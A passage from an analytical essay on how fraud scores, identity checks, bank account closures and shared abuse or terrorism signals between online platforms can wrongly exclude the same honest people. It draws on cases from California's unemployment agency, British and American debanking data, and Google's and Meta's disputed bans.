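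In December 2020 the EDD hired Pondera, a firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims made before it started using ID.me. The department had received a federal grant for Pondera's software in 2013 and dropped the software in 2016 because of the cost, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024).

Pondera and the EDD identified 1.1 million claims as potentially fraudulent. The department stopped payment on all of them without warning, and told the claimants to verify their identity through ID.me or lose their accounts permanently. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives the department's count as of 18 February, a few weeks after the payments stopped:

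| Outcome so far | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email asking them to | 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

The rows add up to about 1.01 million, so the count leaves out some claims. Of the 480,000 people who succeeded, failed or gave up, 71,000 (15%) failed or gave up. Most of the products in Fatima and colleagues' study rejected honest people at about the same rate, though some of the 71,000 were no doubt fraudsters.

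More than 600,000 legitimate claimants eventually got their accounts reopened after weeks of missed payments, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022). At least 55% of the flags were therefore wrong, and only 6% would have been right if the 67,000 cases in the February count were the only fraud. The false-positive rate among all the legitimate claims that Pondera reviewed was at least 6%, somewhat above the 5% that banks usually tolerate.

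Those figures are bad but not extraordinary for a fraud score. In the example of the million applicants, 69% of flags were wrong. Pondera's flags were also right far more often than the one in 500 that staff had managed by hand, though on different claims. The EDD's main failure was to stop payments before asking for proof of identity, when many of the people affected had no other income. A flag that was more likely wrong than right was a good reason to ask for that proof, but not to stop the money first.

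Honest claimants whom Pondera flagged were supposed to clear themselves through an identity check, but the check depended on a second vendor, ID.me, and on an email that 454,000 people had not opened. An unemployed worker whom Pondera wrongly flagged and ID.me wrongly rejected lost the benefit. Nobody knows how many such people there were, because the EDD counted claimants in the regular state programme as fraudulent if they did not confirm their identity. The Legislative Analyst's Office objected that many of them had already used up their benefits and had no reason to log in, while others may have given up in frustration. The EDD estimated $1.3 billion in fraud against the state programme by this method, but the office thought the true figure could be as low as $100 million.

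The episode was one of several. The California State Auditor reported in January 2021 that the EDD had told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards without a plan for unfreezing legitimate claimants' cards or a full understanding of which cards were frozen. The department later froze 345,000 disability claims on suspicion of fraud, according to the Los Angeles news outlet LAist. In 2022 the governor proposed continuing to use the Thomson Reuters software. The Legislative Analyst's Office advised the legislature to reject the proposal because the software had harmed several hundred thousand legitimate claimants and was unlikely to be useful now that ID.me was checking new claimants.

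California's reports do not show whether other states used the same tool. Other states had reason to want one, since people in Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Nevada and Rhode Island filed more unemployment claims in 2020 than there were workers. Most people claim in only one state, so if several states used the tool, it would rarely cut off the same person twice. It would more likely make the same kinds of mistakes with different people, and each state would have to discover those mistakes itself unless the vendor or another state passed on what California had learned.

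### How much fraud the vendors prevent

GAO estimated that fraudsters took up to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, with identity fraud a major contributor. FinRegLab's *Innovations for Identity Proofing and Transaction Monitoring* (2024) notes that identity-related suspicious activity has more than doubled since the pandemic, and that identity theft can wipe out victims' savings and damage their credit reports. An identity check that stops a criminal also protects the person being impersonated.

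Even where fraud clearly fell, it is difficult to tell how much the vendors contributed. In California, fraudulent claims in the programme for self-employed workers dropped sharply after the EDD stopped automatically paying new claimants for earlier weeks, a practice that had made first payments worth thousands of dollars. They continued to fall after the EDD began using ID.me. The Legislative Analyst's Office concluded that ID.me may have reduced fraud further and that it sped up payments by sparing many claims a manual review. Both conclusions seem fair, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects on fraud.

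Vendors make bolder claims. Stripe claims an average fraud reduction of 32% for businesses that use Radar, and a 71% reduction in suspected fraud over five months for payments through services such as PayPal and Klarna. Without a comparison group, an outsider can't tell how much of either reduction would have happened anyway. Haywood Talcove, who runs LexisNexis's government business, told a congressional subcommittee that checking identity at the start, ending self-certification and monitoring afterward would save federal, state and local government $1 trillion a year. LexisNexis did not explain to Nextgov/FCW how he arrived at his figures. GAO's highest estimate of the federal government's annual losses to all fraud is $521 billion.

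Wrongly refused applicants are hard to distinguish from stopped fraudsters. Arun Vemury, who directs Homeland Security's biometric testing centre, told Nextgov/FCW that when a system rejects a real person, it is easy to assume that it caught a fraudster, and that an abandoned application could be either a thwarted attack or somebody who gave up. Vendors often depend on their clients to report how many honest people are blocked, but the clients have the same difficulty. In California, counting every stopped claim as prevented fraud would have overstated the fraud prevented by more than half a million claims.

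The Homeland Security tests avoid this by using volunteers and forgeries whose status the testers already know. They show that the best products are good at both tasks and that many are poor at one or both, but they can't show how much fraud a product stops once criminals adapt to it. In 2025, Login.gov's anti-fraud team found that suspicious accounts had passed even its stricter identity check, and concluded that the service needed another layer of verification. Each added layer also gives honest people another chance to fail. If 90% of them passed before and 95% of those pass the new step, about 86% will get through.

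## Bank account closures

Vendors' checks mostly decide who can open an account. Banks also screen existing customers with every payment for as long as the account stays open, so small error rates add up. If an honest customer has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alert in any month, the chance of at least one alert in ten years is about 11%.

Debanking means closing or refusing a bank account against the customer's wishes. In Britain and the United States, the public debate has mostly been about whether banks drop people for their opinions. The question for correlated exclusion is why several banks would drop the same person. The banks may have used the same database or model, but they may also have followed the same law or read the same newspaper article.

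### From an alert to a closed account

In the care worker's case, the bank took several steps between the £900 payment and the closure:

1. Software compares each payment with a set of rules and with the account's usual pattern. The former flatmate has never paid into the account before, and most of the money goes out the same evening for rent. Mule accounts also receive money from new senders and empty quickly.
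2. The score passes the bank's threshold, and the software raises an alert.
3. An analyst looks at the account's history, perhaps asks the care worker about the payment, and either clears the alert or passes the case on.
4. If the bank suspects a crime, it has to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities.
5. The bank decides whether to keep the account open, restrict it or close it.

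A bank needs only a suspicion to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), far less than the evidence a Cifas marker requires, and filing does not by itself oblige it to close the account. Other banks can't look up the report, so it does not make them refuse the customer in the way a marker can.

In practice, though, American banks close accounts when a customer has accumulated too many reports, according to *Understanding Debanking* (2026), a study by Nicholas Anthony for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A transaction close to $10,000 is one of the most common reasons for a report, because banks must report cash transactions above that amount and criminals try to stay below it.

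Suppose a café owner in Ohio deposits between $9,000 and $9,900 in cash every Friday because that is what the café takes in. The deposits look like an attempt to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, so the bank files a suspicious activity report. A second report three months later adds no new information because it describes the same habit. If the bank then closes the account, the owner will probably set off the same alert at the next bank, which follows the same rule. Inflation has also made the limit stricter. The Cato Institute calculates that it would now be at least $86,000 if it had been adjusted since 1970.

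### Why closing is the cheaper mistake

A bank can be fined hundreds of millions of dollars for keeping a criminal's account, but if it closes an honest customer's account, it loses that customer's business and may have to pay a little compensation. In the disputed Cifas cases described earlier, the ombudsman service proposed or ordered payments of £150 and £200.

Let q be the probability that a customer with an alert is a criminal, V the profit the bank expects from an honest customer, and L its expected loss from keeping a criminal. Closing the account is cheaper for the bank if

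q·L > (1 − q)·V, or equivalently q > V / (V + L)

If keeping a dishonest customer carries a one-in-50,000 chance of a $500 million fine, it costs the bank $10,000 on average. If an honest customer is worth $300, the bank does better to close an account once q, the probability that the customer is dishonest, passes 2.9%, even though about 97 out of 100 customers at that level are honest. These figures are invented but plausible.

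The customer's own loss does not appear in this sum. If an honest person loses $3,000 in late rent, missed wages and the like, and the bank had to count that too, it would close accounts only when q passed 25%. In the earlier example based on one large bank's data, 13% of the flagged people were fraudsters. At that rate, closing every flagged account is good for the bank but bad for the bank and its customers taken together. (A full count would also include the victims whose stolen money passes through mule accounts, which would bring the 25% down again.)

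The same figures suggest why a bank might not review flagged accounts carefully. Among 100 flagged customers, the 87 honest ones are together worth $26,100 to the bank, so even a perfect review is worthwhile only if it costs less than $261 per customer. If an honest, richer customer is worth $10,000, the bank should keep the account until q reaches 50%, so the pressure to close accounts falls mostly on people with small balances.

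American law also forbids banks to tell customers about a SAR, so a mistake that led to one is hard to correct. The Cato Institute wants Congress to end this secrecy, but accepts that banks would still lean towards closing accounts while they must file reports and can be held responsible for missing one.

Banks under the same law weigh much the same risks and costs when deciding whom to serve. *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that banks often refused certain groups because of general worries about them or the cost of extra checks. Charities had trouble answering banks' requests for information, and some people with learning disabilities could not get an account because the bank assumed they needed a power of attorney. Others had no utility bill to prove their address. Someone without a utility bill can be refused at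 every bank that asks for one, and such shared requirements probably make refusals coincide more than any exchange of data between banks does.

### What the British figures count

British banks ended 453,230 customer relationships over financial crime in 2024/25, about ten times the 45,091 they ended in 2016/17, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The FCA released the figures in response to a freedom of information request. The annual total fell only once in that period, in 2022/23.

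| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 194,084 | Money mules whom 25 firms removed as customers |
| 2024 | more than 225,000 | People identified as money mules |
| 2025 | 238,396 | Accounts closed on suspicion of muling |
| 2024/25 | 453,230 | Relationships that retail and wholesale banks ended mainly because of financial crime |

The 2024 figure comes from Rolfe's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*, which reports a rise of 23% in a year. The 2025 figure comes from a Ukrainian news report, Chernenko's *238 тысяч подозрительных счетов в год* (2026). The two figures may not be comparable, since a mule can have several accounts.

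These figures count closures without separating criminals from honest customers. The tenfold rise probably reflects a mix of more crime, better detection and greater caution. If 5% of the closures in 2024/25 were mistaken, they affected about 22,700 customers, and if 20% were, about 90,600. Organised groups are still moving dirty money despite the closures, according to Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026).

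A shared database could easily spread mistakes about mules, but banks leave most of these closures out of it. The FCA examined the subject in *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025). The 25 firms reported only 37% of the 194,084 mules to the Cifas database, according to Comsure's *FCA report on money is muling*. About 122,000 people therefore lost an account without getting a marker from the firm that closed it. The share reported varied from 6% at one firm to 66% at another, according to *FCA finds that firms are falling short in their efforts*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes. The care worker's chance of being refused elsewhere would thus have depended heavily on which bank closed the account.

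The FCA regards the low reporting rate as a failing. It reviewed cases where a firm had closed a mule's account without filing a marker, and disagreed with the firm in nearly a third. If those cases were typical, correct reporting would have added about 40,000 markers, some of which would have stopped mules from opening another account. But in most of the cases the FCA did not dispute the decision to close the account and file nothing, which suggests that a bank can reasonably close an account on evidence too weak for a marker. Requiring a marker for every closure would pass that weak evidence on to more than 800 organisations.

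Banks also seem to treat the same conduct differently. *Inside the minds of money mules*, the law firm TLT's account of research for the Home Office, reports that bank staff admitted their responses to muling varied between institutions. The mules said banks had closed their accounts without explanation, and some were victims of exploitation as well as offenders. Inconsistent treatment is hard to defend as fair, but it gives an honest person whose account is closed a better chance at a second or third bank.

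Britain's safety net is the basic bank account, which has no overdraft or fees. Nine banks must offer it, and customers held about 7.4 million of them in June 2023. These banks can refuse an eligible applicant for only a few reasons, which include financial crime but not reputational risk, the danger that a customer's bad name will harm the bank. The account therefore helps people whom banks dislike or find unprofitable, but many people with a fraud flag still can't get one. The FCA found that some banks report very low refusal rates because they run their financial crime checks before they offer an applicant the basic account, so the official rates don't show how many people are excluded this way.

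### Government pressure and commercial choice

The Cato Institute divides debanking into four kinds. Debanking is governmental if an authority orders a closure or makes a customer too expensive to serve, operational if the bank no longer wants the business, and political or religious if the bank objects to the customer's beliefs. The institute concludes that most cases are governmental.

That conclusion depends a good deal on the definition of "governmental", which covers any closure that stems from the cost or risk of money-laundering law. The café owner's case therefore counts the same as a direct order from a regulator. The conclusion also relies on cases that became public, since nobody has counted closures by cause. These two kinds of closure are worth separating in the study of correlated exclusion, because a better model could have spared the café owner but no model would help a customer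 whom the regulator has told banks to drop.

The evidence of direct pressure is good because regulators put some of it in writing. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises American banks, sent private letters telling banks to pause their cryptocurrency business and never followed up. In 2018 the head of New York's financial regulator urged banks and insurers to reconsider their dealings with the National Rifle Association. In Operation Choke Point, the Justice Department set out to stop fraudulent businesses but soon targeted payday lenders, pawn shops and gun shops. The FDIC once listed 30 categories of business that might harm a bank's reputation.

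A regulator's letter to many banks makes their refusals coincide as effectively as a shared risk score does. If five of these banks turn away a crypto company, their refusals reflect one judgment, the regulator's, so r in the earlier formula is close to 1. Courts and legislators can at least examine the letter.

Pressure can also work by raising banks' costs. The Government Accountability Office found that banks near the Mexican border had to monitor accounts so intensively that some closed branches there and shut down accounts. Several banks withdrew from the same customers under one rule, without needing to suspect any particular person.

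Closures for commercial reasons rarely make the news. The Cato Institute gives repeated overdrafts and late payments as typical reasons. In Britain, the most common reasons banks gave for refusing, suspending or closing accounts were dormancy and concerns about financial crime. Closure for dormancy is unlikely to cause the customer trouble at other banks.

The controversial examples concern whole industries. Bank of America dropped some gun manufacturers in 2018, and JPMorgan Chase stopped financing private prisons in 2019 after protests. The institute finds these cases less worrying because Bank of America kept other gun makers as customers and those it dropped could use other banks. That argument is weaker when many banks have similar policies. *Preliminary Findings* (2025), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), covers the nine largest national banks the agency regulates.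 Between 2020 and 2023, most of them restricted finance for new coal projects and private prisons, and several restricted it for firearms companies. Some restrictions were outright refusals, and others only required a senior employee to approve the customer.

The OCC's examples come from the banks' own policies, and none involves a shared model or database. The banks faced the same protesters and journalists, and several published similar environmental commitments. They most likely refused these customers because they were worried about the same publicity. A coal company that three of them turned down might still have found a willing lender among the country's many smaller banks, though perhaps not for a loan of the same size.

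### Politics and religion

Political debanking became a British scandal in 2023, when the private bank Coutts dropped Nigel Farage, a prominent campaigner for Brexit, as a customer. The bank had noted a reputational risk and concerns about his political views, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs* (2023). The heads of Coutts and its parent company, NatWest, resigned.

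The FCA then collected data from 34 firms for *UK Payment Accounts* (2023). According to the FCA's announcement of the results, the firms' answers suggested that politics was not the main reason for any closure in the year to June 2023. This doesn't rule out politics as a secondary reason, and the firms had supplied the answers themselves, quickly. Finextra's *FCA finds no proof of de-banking politicians in initial findings* quotes one critic who called the exercise a whitewash, and the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, who said more work was needed to be sure.

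In the follow-up, the FCA read samples of case files and came to the same conclusion. Some banks had known a customer's politics, but their records gave other reasons for their decisions. However, some firms had not kept files or had written very little in them, and some listed a large share of closures under "other". Firms sometimes used "reputational risk" to mean something else, such as concern for staff safety. The review also left out the treatment of politicians under money-laundering rules, which the FCA examined separately. Those rules require extra checks on politicians at every bank, so they could easily lead several banks to refuse the same person. The FCA's work is good evidence that British banks seldom close accounts over politics, but it can't rule out individual cases.

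Reuters reviewed 8,361 American complaints about account closures and found that only 35, or 0.4%, contained the word "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". The Cato Institute takes this as a sign that political and religious debanking barely exist. But the count is weak evidence, because customers often don't know why a bank closed their account and may guess wrong. The conservative commentator Michael Knowles publicly blamed his payment problems on his opinions, then reported a day later that the cause was an administrative error by the government. The search would also miss a complaint that mentioned "Muslim" or "Islam" but none of the four words.

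That omission matters because Muslims are the religious group with the clearest evidence of trouble. Surveys cited by the institute found that Muslims were more than twice as likely as the general public to have problems with financial institutions, mainly over international transfers and flagged keywords. The institute attributes this to geography and money-laundering rules, not to hostility towards Islam. It may be right about the motive, but a family whose transfers set off an alert at every bank faces much the same problem either way.

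Of the systems banks share, keyword software is the most plausible cause of coinciding refusals, because two banks that use similar lists of places and names will stop the same transfers. Customer surveys can't show whether the banks bought the same software, adopted the same official guidance or had the same worries.

The best-known closures of Christian groups' accounts are less clear-cut than the headlines suggested. In 2023, Bank of America closed the accounts of Indigenous Advance Ministries, a group working in Uganda. One account was later found to belong to a debt-collection agency that the group had not disclosed. The National Committee for Religious Freedom could have kept its accounts if it had answered questions about its tax status.

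The most prominent dispute concerns Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, banks reportedly closed more than 300 accounts associated with the Trump Organization. The company sued Capital One, which has pointed to money-laundering concerns. In January 2026 Trump also sued JPMorgan Chase and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, alleging political motives, which the bank denies. The Cato Institute thinks it much more likely that the banks feared legal trouble, because Trump and his associates were under civil and criminal investigation. Cato infers this from the timing, which is also consistent with a bank that just wanted to drop a controversial customer.

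Two banks could have closed the same family's accounts without using a common database, since newspapers widely covered the attack and the investigations. They could also have received similar alerts from a screening vendor. If either bank filed suspicious activity reports, the law prevents it from showing them to the customer, so even a trial may not establish which explanation is correct.

### American policy since 2025

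Trump signed an executive order on debanking in August 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal and State Efforts Intensify Focus on 'Debanking'* (2026), the order covers refusals based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on a lawful business that the bank disfavours for political reasons. It told federal regulators to remove reputational risk from their supervision and to search for past cases. The federal Small Business Administration, which supports business lending, instructed more than 5,000 lenders to offer renewed access to customers they had dropped for such reasons.

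The OCC had already stopped examining banks for reputational risk in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. Banks have little reason to object, since the old rule gave examiners a vague ground for criticising them. Dropping it mainly helps customers who attract bad publicity. Money-laundering law and its fines are still in place, so the café owner is no better off. The OCC's head, Jonathan Gould, has said the agency is also reviewing its money-laundering supervision and whether its own actions encouraged debanking.

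In a Banking Dive article, Georgetown law professor Adam Levitin called the OCC's preliminary findings of December 2025 a "nothing burger" because they showed extra scrutiny of some industries, not refusals, and because the banks had broken no law. The OCC's full report, published in October 2026, considerably weakened the first objection. After examining nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents, the agency found that all nine banks had maintained policies that may have led them to deny or limit services over customers' beliefs or lawful business, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026).

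*Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes individual cases. PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees expressed concern about its conservative owners, and one employee said the owners' public views ran against the bank's values. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to its politics. Capital One refused both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights organisation, so it seems to have been avoiding controversy more than opposing one party. The evidence is weaker in some other cases. TD Bank worried about the views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that wanted a pandemic loan, but the nonprofit withdrew because it did not qualify.

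JPMorgan's altered records also bear on the British findings, because a regulator that relies on case files will miss a motive that employees have deleted. Gould called the American evidence "irrefutable", and it does establish that political refusals happened at large banks, but not how often. The OCC acknowledged that it could not measure the extent of debanking or its cost to customers. Most of the published examples concern organisations and companies, not people with current accounts.

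JPMorgan Chase told Brown that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination and that it has improved its practices. It also blamed years of regulatory scrutiny for excessive caution across the industry. The other banks let the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that supports the move away from reputational risk, reply for them. The OCC accepts that money-laundering rules can justify a refusal but warns that banks can use them as a "pretext". An outsider usually can't tell a real suspicion from a pretext, especially if the bank is not allowed to disclose the reports behind its suspicion. Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) reports that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is now taking action against the nine banks.

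Some of the policies in the preliminary findings also applied to individuals. One bank noted that customers with negative press coverage might need a heightened review, and another told staff to escalate relationships that could cause bad news coverage. These rules could easily lead several banks to refuse the same person, since every bank can find the same article and vendors such as Regulatory DataCorp sell this kind of screening. The OCC did not report whether the banks searched the news themselves or bought the alerts.

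Several states have gone further than the federal government. Florida prohibits banks from refusing customers for any reason that is not quantitative, impartial and risk-based, and Tennessee has a similar law for its largest banks and for insurers. These laws make it harder for an employee to reject a customer out of personal dislike. But a vendor's risk score is quantitative, applies to everyone and is meant to measure risk, so it is the easiest reason for a bank to defend. If banks respond by relying more on the same few scores, they will refuse fewer people for their opinions, and their mistakes will more often affect the same honest customers.

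## Account bans that spread across online services

Someone whose bank closes an account can apply to another bank. An online account is harder to replace because it may hold years of messages and photographs and give access to other services. A ban can spread when the platform passes information to other companies, or when other services rely on the banned account for login, email or a phone number. A payment network or a government can also set a rule that many companies have to follow. Platforms that use the same outside vendor to verify identities also share its mistakes, as banks do.

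### Signals about child abuse

Lantern is a programme through which companies warn each other about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched it in 2023. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had joined by the end of 2025, including Meta, Discord, Roblox and Western Union.

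A warning, which Lantern calls a signal, passes through these steps:

1. A company finds a breach of its own child-safety rules. Its staff review the case, choose a label such as "grooming" or "sextortion" (sexual blackmail), and upload the signal.
2. Other members look for related activity on their own services.
3. A member that finds some must review it and can act only if it breaks that member's own rules. Lantern does not trigger automatic bans.

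The signals can be web addresses, keywords, account details such as usernames and email addresses, or hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of files. The table combines the 2025 figures with those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 |
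| Account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| All signals | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Accounts that recipients acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Companies that reported outcomes | 10 | 26 |

Account information is the type of shared signal that can most directly spread a ban from one service to another. Companies shared 87% less of it in 2025, even though the total number of signals more than tripled. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse this decline because a recipient is more likely to find an offender if it has several details to search for.

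One case shows why companies want to share information about accounts. Meta found a man who was distributing abuse images and seemed to be paying for access to children. Information from Meta led Block, which runs Cash App, to 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of such images. Block closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities, Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts, and the police made several arrests. Block would have struggled to recognise these payments without Meta's help, since a transfer for abuse images looks much like any other transfer.

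A payment company would struggle to notice that a signal is wrong, because it may see only that someone sent $50, while a gaming platform can read the suspect's chat messages. As with a Cifas marker, the company that made the accusation holds most of the evidence. The Tech Coalition acknowledged in its 2024 report that financial institutions often needed more context to investigate properly.

So far, payment firms do not seem to have acted on signals indiscriminately. In a pilot that ended in 2025, technology companies sent them 1,935 signals, which helped trigger 108 investigations, according to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*. Technology companies could share a signal only if they had confirmed a financial element, and the payment firms could not send signals back.

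In another pilot, one platform gave a second platform the usernames of people it had confirmed were posting abuse images. The second platform investigated and acted against 73.5% of them. Some of the other 26.5% may have been the right people, with accounts that were inactive or showed no sign of abuse. Others may have been strangers, because different people can use the same username on different services. Banks have the same problem when they match customers by name.

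BSR, a consultancy the Tech Coalition hired to assess Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that some members might review signals less diligently than others. It also pointed out that if several companies close a person's accounts because of one unsubstantiated signal, the person has to appeal to each company separately. Only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. Members deleted 453 pieces of account information in 2025, but the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each deletion, so nobody can tell from its records how many were deleted because they were mistakes and how many because their storage period had ended.

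### Fingerprints of terrorist material

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) began in 2017 with four technology companies and had 39 members at the end of 2025. Its database contains about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 different images, videos and documents, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Some hashes match only exact copies of a file, while others also match similar versions, such as a cropped image.

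When someone uploads a file, a member's software can compute the file's hash and compare it with the database. Each member decides under its own rules how to respond to a match, and removal is not automatic. The database contains no information about users, so a platform can't use it to find out whether another has banned somebody.

Members of the hash database share a judgment about each file, which can affect anyone who posts it. Suppose a historian uploads the same file, a clip from an Islamic State video, to five platforms that use the database. All five will probably get a match. The hash can't show that the historian posted the clip to criticise it, so the outcome depends on whether each platform's reviewers look at the context.

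About three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour are included for glorifying terrorist acts, and 16% for graphic violence. Glorification is often harder to judge than whether something shows a killing. Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label and inclusion, but only about 2% of hashes had such feedback at the end of 2025, the same share as GIFCT (2025) reported a year earlier. The vast majority of the feedback was positive, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because members choose which hashes to comment on and the other 98% have no feedback.

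The database originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT added attackers' own recordings after the 2019 Christchurch shootings, and later their manifestos. Civil-society organisations objected to the database's growing use and scope, and to a persistent lack of transparency, in a letter published by the American digital-rights group CDT (2020). GIFCT now publishes much more about what the database contains. It says the wider scope is partly meant to reduce the bias towards Islamist extremism in counter-terrorism work. That is a fair reason to include other movements, but the wider scope also gives members more material to misjudge.

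The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, runs a stricter list for images of child sexual abuse. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, human assessors grade every image, and a separate team checks their work. Judging such an image also takes less context than judging terrorist propaganda, since there is rarely an innocent reason to post one.

### When other services depend on the banned account

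In February 2021, a San Francisco father, whom press reports call Mark, photographed his young son for a doctor. Google flagged a photo and a video as child sexual abuse material and closed his account. According to The Independent, he lost his emails, his contacts and the pictures he had stored with Google. He also lost his phone service, which Google Fi, the company's mobile network, provided. He got a new number from another provider but could not get into accounts linked to his old number.

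Those other services had relied on Mark's phone number to identify him, and he no longer had it. None of them had judged him or received a signal about him. A low error rate at each service does not protect against this kind of exclusion, because the services make no decision about the person.

The San Francisco police investigated Mark and found no crime. Techdirt's *Horrifying* quotes the original newspaper report, in which the investigator said he had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. The ban had cut off both, which the police could have used to clear him sooner. Mark learned about the investigation from a letter in December 2021, ten months after he took the pictures.

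Google had refused Mark's request for a review. After the case became public in 2022, Google said that specialists check flagged content, consult paediatricians and reinstate accounts closed in error. Gizmodo noted, however, that the company had not reinstated Mark's account or that of another parent in a similar case. Google now says it will review up to two appeals about child-abuse flags and close any further ones.

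Mark's photographs were new, so no list of known abuse images could have contained them. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* describes the false-positive rate of matching uploads against confirmed images as "incredibly low". It does not give the rate, and the claim does not cover software that tries to recognise new images such as his. In the same article, Google reports about 270,000 account suspensions in half a year. If one in a thousand were wrong, 270 accounts would have been suspended by mistake.

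Matching files to known abuse images can also lead to an unjust ban. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) describes how Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an app developer, after he uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive. The dataset did contain abuse images, but Russo says he did not know that. He remained locked out for months after reporting the dataset to child-safety organisations. Other researchers who stored the same dataset on Google Drive could have had the same problem.

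### Meta's disputed bans

In 2025 many users of Instagram and Facebook complained that Meta, which owns both, had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC, according to CTV News. One was Yassmine Boussihmed, a 26-year-old from the Netherlands who lost her dress shop's account, which had more than 5,000 followers. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Meta acted on her account and two others after the BBC raised them, but did not comment on the cases.

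A ban at Meta can cover several services without any exchange between companies, because Meta owns them. WSB-TV's *2 moms say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram* reports that Meta permanently disabled both of Tara Hanover's accounts and her teenage daughter's. When services have the same owner, r in the earlier formula can be close to 1. The daughter's ban seems to have followed from the family connection, though Meta may have had a separate reason.

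In July 2025, under pressure from authorities to act faster against abuse, Meta announced the removal of 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. It also tightened its rules that month. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, found that users could now lose their whole account for liking or saving abusive content, when the guidelines had previously mentioned only restrictions on some features. This change probably put innocent users at greater risk of losing their accounts, because it is much easier to like a post by accident than to upload one.

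Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem, according to TechRound. It is unclear from the complaints to the BBC whether there was one. The 500 people who complained are 0.08% of 635,000, but most people with a wrongly closed account would never write to the BBC, and some of those who did may have broken the rules. Meta restored some accounts only after a journalist asked about them, so its ordinary process had left some mistakes in place.

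These bans far outnumber Lantern's signals about accounts. Meta said it removed 4 million accounts worldwide in 2025, along with 36 million pieces of content that exploited children, according to The Wire (2026). Even if every account signal in Lantern that year had come from Meta and concerned a different account, the signals would have covered fewer than 0.2% of the accounts Meta removed. Most people Meta wrongly bans are therefore more likely to lose other services through a linked account than through Lantern.

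### Benefits of sharing and missing error rates

The case for sharing signals about child abuse is strong. In one Lantern case, signals from Twitch, a live-streaming service, led Meta to the Facebook account of a football coach in Britain who appeared to be coercing boys into making abuse images. Police arrested him, and his academy removed him from its website. Another began with a report from Meta, after which Brazilian police rescued an infant during a live call. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a report about a single known image that led to the rescue of three children.

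Companies choose which successes to publish, so these cases don't show how often a signal leads to a success, but they do show that a missed signal can leave a child with an abuser. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion in which one participant thought that not using shared hashes and signals probably carried larger human-rights risks than using them. That seems right for child abuse. The evidence for counter-terrorism sharing is thinner, because GIFCT counts hashes and responses to attacks, and neither count measures the harm the database prevented.

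The same discussion concluded that Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages are more likely to face wrongful enforcement, and that small platforms have less capacity to check the information they receive. Since 2025, Lantern has required companies that share information about a suspected offender who is a minor to take extra care to verify it, and the Tech Coalition works with them to limit sharing to the company directly concerned.

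The documented wrongful bans described here resulted from a platform's own decision. No public account of them traces a second company's ban to a shared signal. This is only mildly reassuring, because banned users usually can't know whether a signal existed.

Lantern's and GIFCT's reports don't give an error rate. Lantern's reports also omit how many signals recipients rejected as unfounded and how many users successfully appealed a ban based on one. They count the accounts that companies acted against, so a wrongly closed account would count as a success unless the company corrected its figures. Roblox and Discord once found that Meta's signals matched accounts they had already removed and took this as support for their earlier decisions, but the match is good support only if they had banned those accounts on their own evidence.

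BSR warned that greater transparency could help offenders manipulate Lantern, expose its members to legal scrutiny and attract governments that want user data. These are good reasons to protect methods and individual cases, but they hardly apply to an annual count of reversed bans. GIFCT could also estimate the error rate of its hash database from a small sample. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 hashes at random and found 20 that did not belong, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 3%.

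### Payment rules and sanctions

Payment networks can exclude people without sharing any information about them. A shop that accepts cards has to follow the card networks' rules, which its bank or payment company passes on. If a network forbids a kind of product, the shop can't avoid the ban by switching to another payment company that uses the same network.

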